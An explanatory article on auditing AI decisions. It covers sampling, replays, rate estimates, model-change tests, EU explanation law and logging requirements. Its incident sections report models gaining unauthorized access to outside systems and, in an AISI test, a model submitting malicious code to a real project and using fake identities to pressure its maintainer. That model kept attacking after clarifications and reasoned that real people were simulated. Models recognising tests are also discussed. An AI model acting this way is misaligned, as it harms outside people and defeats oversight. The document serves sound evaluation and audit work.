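To estimate a rate from an incident, an auditor needs to know how many runs there were and how thorough the search was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model might have had internet access, and found three incidents where a model gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched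 roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 in 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 in 100 million. To measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance, the denominator should include only runs in which the model could have reached an outside system, which is not the case for either figure. The wider search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked but doesn't show how many unfamiliar incidents it would miss.

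### What logs and weights add

If the bank recorded its settings, the auditor can rerun the application under the same decoding policy. Without that record, the reruns may measure a different system. For example, an auditor who set the temperature to zero to get stable results might see only approvals and wrongly conclude that the refusal couldn't have happened.

If the bank also recorded the random draws and the auditor can run the same model, the auditor can replay the run to find a line's fixed-noise effect. A replay also helps check that the record is genuine. If two models' next-token probabilities differ by a total variation distance of 0.1, they produce the same token at most 90% of the time, however they share the draws. If the distance is that large at every position, the wrong model has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reproducing a 200-token response. A failed replay is harder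 to interpret, because small rounding differences between servers can change a token too.

With access to the weights, the auditor can calculate the probability of every token in the transcript without sampling. If the stated truncation rule would have removed one of them, either the record or the stated settings must be wrong. The same is true if the bank says it uses greedy decoding but the transcript contains a token that was clearly not the most probable. The auditor can also change the network's activations to test how they affected the decision.

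However, the auditor can't determine from the weights alone which decoding policy the bank used, and still has to sample responses to estimate the refusal rate.

### Behaviour that greedy tests miss

Many safety tests use greedy decoding and look at one response to each question. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) criticizes this practice after studying unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information from a model. In greedy tests, the training appeared to have worked, but sampled responses still revealed some of the information. The paper proposes sampling many responses and reporting an upper bound on the probability of a leak, calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method for yes-or-no outcomes.

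Suppose a model's greedy response withholds a private address, but 1% of its sampled responses include it. Repeating greedy decoding won't reveal the leak. An auditor who samples 100 responses has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of seeing the address at least once.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model is to reveal information it was supposed to unlearn when a user samples $k$ responses. On three widely used benchmarks, almost all the unlearning methods they tested left information that sampling could recover. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) similarly found that testing only one greedy response overestimates how well a model resists attempts to make it give harmful answers.

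### Forecasting rare behaviour

Counting fails when a company can test thousands of prompts but its users will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test prompt produces an unwanted response, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. They convert each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

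and look at the share of prompts that score above each value. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the highest probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. Then $-\log p$ is 9.2 for the first and 13.8 for the second, so it falls by a third each time prompts become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, it falls to 2.7 for the worst of a million prompts, a probability of about 6.5%. A company that ran each of its 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

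Jones and colleagues used the method to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, so it may be far too low if people deliberately search for prompts that produce the behaviour. The auditor also needs a way to measure very small probabilities. Measuring the probability of one specified text is easy if token probabilities are available, but measuring that of a behaviour that can take many forms is much harder.

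### Detecting a silent model change

An auditor can learn about a past decision by rerunning the system only if the system hasn't changed since. A company that serves a model may compress it to save money, retrain it or change its hidden instructions without telling customers. An auditor can't detect such a change from one new response, because responses vary from run to run even when the system stays the same.

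Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples from a service with samples from a reference copy of the model. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are responses from the reference, $y$ and $y'$ are responses from the service, and $k$ measures how similar two responses are. For the loan assistant, $k$ can be 1 if two decisions match and 0 if they don't. Suppose an update raises the refusal rate from 0.4 to 0.5. Two old decisions match 52% of the time, two new decisions match 50% of the time, and an old decision matches a new one 50% of the time. The result is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2(0.50) = 0.02.

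To have an 80% chance of detecting this change from the decisions on one application, an auditor would need about 390 runs before the update and 390 after. Comparing full texts over many prompts is more efficient. With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test by Gao and colleagues had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the changes they tried. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 had output distributions different from those of the weights Meta had released.

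Nobody outside the company that makes a closed model has a reference copy of it. The bank would therefore have to save responses to a fixed set of prompts when it starts using the model. An auditor could later compare them with new responses to the same prompts. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was in the model, the settings or the hidden instructions.

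### From one incident to thousands of replays

AISI's investigation of a July 2026 incident started from a single trajectory and worked outwards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which models had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated computer network. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

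AISI's security team found this run after noticing unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which let them measure how often a model took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. This happened in ten runs. Nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's parallel analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

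The behaviour appeared in nine of 43 runs, which would give an interval of 10% to 36% for its rate if the runs were independent and alike. They were not independent, because one agent left public messages with accounts and files that later agents found and used. They also differed, because in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI concluded only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts.

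*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replays AISI ran next. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces it with a summary. AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up the results of the model's tool calls, so nothing the model did reached the real internet.

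The edits added as many as 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and others that the internet was live or that the attack wouldn't help find the data. The researchers tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, with 25 runs at each, for a total of 225 runs per model and 2,250 across the ten models.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
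| All 16 clarifications added | Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run |
| An instruction not to attack added to the 16 clarifications | Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Opus 5.5, a newer model, used instead of Mythos 5 | It never continued the attack |
| A direct question asked instead of resuming the task | After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not said the attack was harmful and out of scope |

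The 95% interval for 25 out of 25 is 86% to 100%, and for 3 out of 25 it is 3% to 31%, so chance can't explain the effect of the instruction. But the instruction came with a statement that the people were real and out of scope, and with an order to undo earlier actions against them, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the added text made the difference.

All these rates describe only what happens after one point in the trajectory. Mythos 5 had already acted against the maintainer before the replays began, so a rate near 100% in the replays is consistent with a much lower rate over complete runs. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

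The summary in the original run called real people "personas" and used the word "sim". The researchers replaced such wording with neutral terms in every experiment, so the replays don't show how much it contributed to the incident.

### What the replays say about the cause

Mythos 5 continued its attacks after receiving the clarifications that the maintainer was real. This is strong evidence against the explanation that it attacked because it lacked that information, at least from that point in the run.

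It is harder to say what did cause the attack. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued, invalidly, that they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring that conclusion. In 25 runs with all the clarifications, they questioned the model after every turn, and it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. But a separate model, which judged only the tool results, found evidence against any connection to the test in 18 of the runs and evidence for a connection in only 1.

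They describe this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. The pattern is clear, but it doesn't show that the false conclusion caused the attack. Mythos 5 also attacked in conditions where it said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. Stated reasons can have little effect on what a model does, as with the survival statements in the blackmail experiment.

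Answers to direct questions are also weak evidence about the original run, because adding a question changes the prompt and therefore the output distribution. The mismatch between models' answers and their behavior depended on the question's wording. Six of seven models often attacked in conditions where they said a real person would be harmed. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear mismatch.

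The cause might lie in training, but replays can't show whether it does. After its own earlier incidents, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for a root cause of the model's biased reasoning and couldn't identify a single one. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but call their evidence indirect.

### Would it happen elsewhere?

To test whether the behaviour was specific to one incident, the same team wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models on them, with 200 to 500 runs per model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

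Opus 4.8 reached its limit on text length in 153 of 200 runs, so its rate of attempts might have been higher with a higher limit. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, three for each of 100 scenarios. If the runs were independent, that would put its rate below about 1%. If the scenario largely determines the outcome, the evidence is closer to that of 100 independent runs, and the rate could be as high as 3%.

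A more serious problem is that the newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Settling this would require scenarios that the models can't tell apart from ordinary work, since running the same scenarios more often would only narrow the intervals.

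### What the law requires

The EU's rules on explaining automated decisions don't distinguish between a sampled response, the distribution it came from and the decoding policy, so which of these each rule applies to is partly a matter of interpretation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act concerns a decision about one person. Under it, the refused applicant could ask the bank to explain the assistant's role in that decision. Mahale argues that the bank's duty doesn't extend to how the system produced its output. The applicant might still be entitled to learn something about the decoding policy, because the assistant has a different role if the bank acts on a single sampled response than if it takes a vote across several or has an employee review the result.

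The July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the Act's logging duties (Article 12) for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so Mahale concludes that it has applied since August 2026, about sixteen months before anyone has to keep the logs that could support an explanation. A bank might object that Section 1 also contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. A court may have to decide whether the right already applies.

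Even when the logging duties apply, they may not help an auditor much with a single refusal. Article 12 is meant to support risk detection and monitoring over a system's lifetime. It sets no minimum content for credit scoring logs, so a bank could comply without recording its random draws. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, but the technical documentation for ten years.

Article 73(6) is more relevant to an auditor's question about cause. The company that provides the system must investigate a serious incident after reporting it. The company must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. Replacing the model could affect that evaluation.

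EU data protection law gives applicants a separate right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person in this position can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

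The ruling concerns one person's result, but it requires an explanation of the method that produced that result. For a sampled decision, that method arguably includes the decoding policy. The Court also said that it may be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the loan assistant, this could mean telling the applicant that removing the line lowers the risk of refusal from 40% to 20%, or that without the line they would have been approved on the same random draws. The Court didn't have to choose between these two explanations, because the case wasn't about a language model that samples its answers.

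### What a record should contain

Mahale proposes a list of what a company should record so that someone can later find out which step caused an agent's decision:

1. An identifier for the run, the order of its steps, and which earlier output each step used.
2. The type of each step, such as a model call, a tool call or a search.
3. Every input and output, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it with the content stored elsewhere.
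4. The rule that turns the run into a decision. This rule must not itself call a model.
5. A key for each random draw that depends only on the run, the step and the number of the repetition.
6. The probabilities from which the sampler drew, or enough information to reconstruct them.
7. The versions of the model, software and hardware, and whether other users' requests can affect the output.
8. Whether it is safe to repeat each tool call.
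9. The outside information that each tool read, and when it read it.
10. The whole record, kept for as long as the technical documentation.
11. One party responsible for the complete record, or a shared key that links the parts held by different companies.
12. The direction of each estimated effect, and how often a figure calculated from the effects was undefined.

The first four items let an auditor reconstruct what happened. Items 5 to 9 make it possible to replay a step with the original draws, and the last three help someone challenge the result.

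Most items on the list add little overhead. Item 5 adds none if the developers build it in from the start, but nobody can add it to old runs. Item 6 adds the most, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a response of 1,000 tokens would need about 200 megabytes. A bank that keeps the exact model and software could recompute the probabilities instead of storing them.

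Item 4 rules out systems in which a second model reads several candidate answers and writes the final one. Mahale excludes them because the second model's randomness would be mixed up with the effect of the step under study.

The list doesn't mention temperature or truncation by name, but a bank should record both, along with the number of runs it discarded. If employees rerun an application until they get the decision they expected, even a perfect record of the last run would not show that they had done so. No company has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale says a complete record makes attribution possible but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

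### Matching claims to evidence

The next table lists claims an auditor might want to make and the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The assistant can refuse this application | One genuine transcript and the settings that produced it |
| The assistant never refuses this application | Sampling can't prove this; $n$ clean runs only put the rate below about $3/n$ |
| The assistant refuses this application about 40% of the time | Hundreds of runs with the same prompt, model and settings |
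| The line raises the refusal rate | Many runs with the line and many without it |
| The line made the difference in this run | The recorded draws, and a replay without the line on the same model and sampler |
| A sentence in the reasoning changed the odds of refusal | Many continuations from just before the sentence and just after it |
| The bank used the settings it says it used | Recorded settings, checked against token probabilities from the weights |
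| The model hasn't changed since the decision | An exact replay of recorded responses; comparing old and new samples can only rule out large changes |
| Incidents like this are rare | The number of runs in which one could have happened, and a search known to find most of them |
| The same behaviour occurs in other situations | New runs in a range of those situations |
| A newer model is safer | Lower rates in tests that neither model recognizes as tests |
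| A dangerous response is likely among a million future prompts | Estimated probabilities for many similar prompts, and a tested method of extrapolation |
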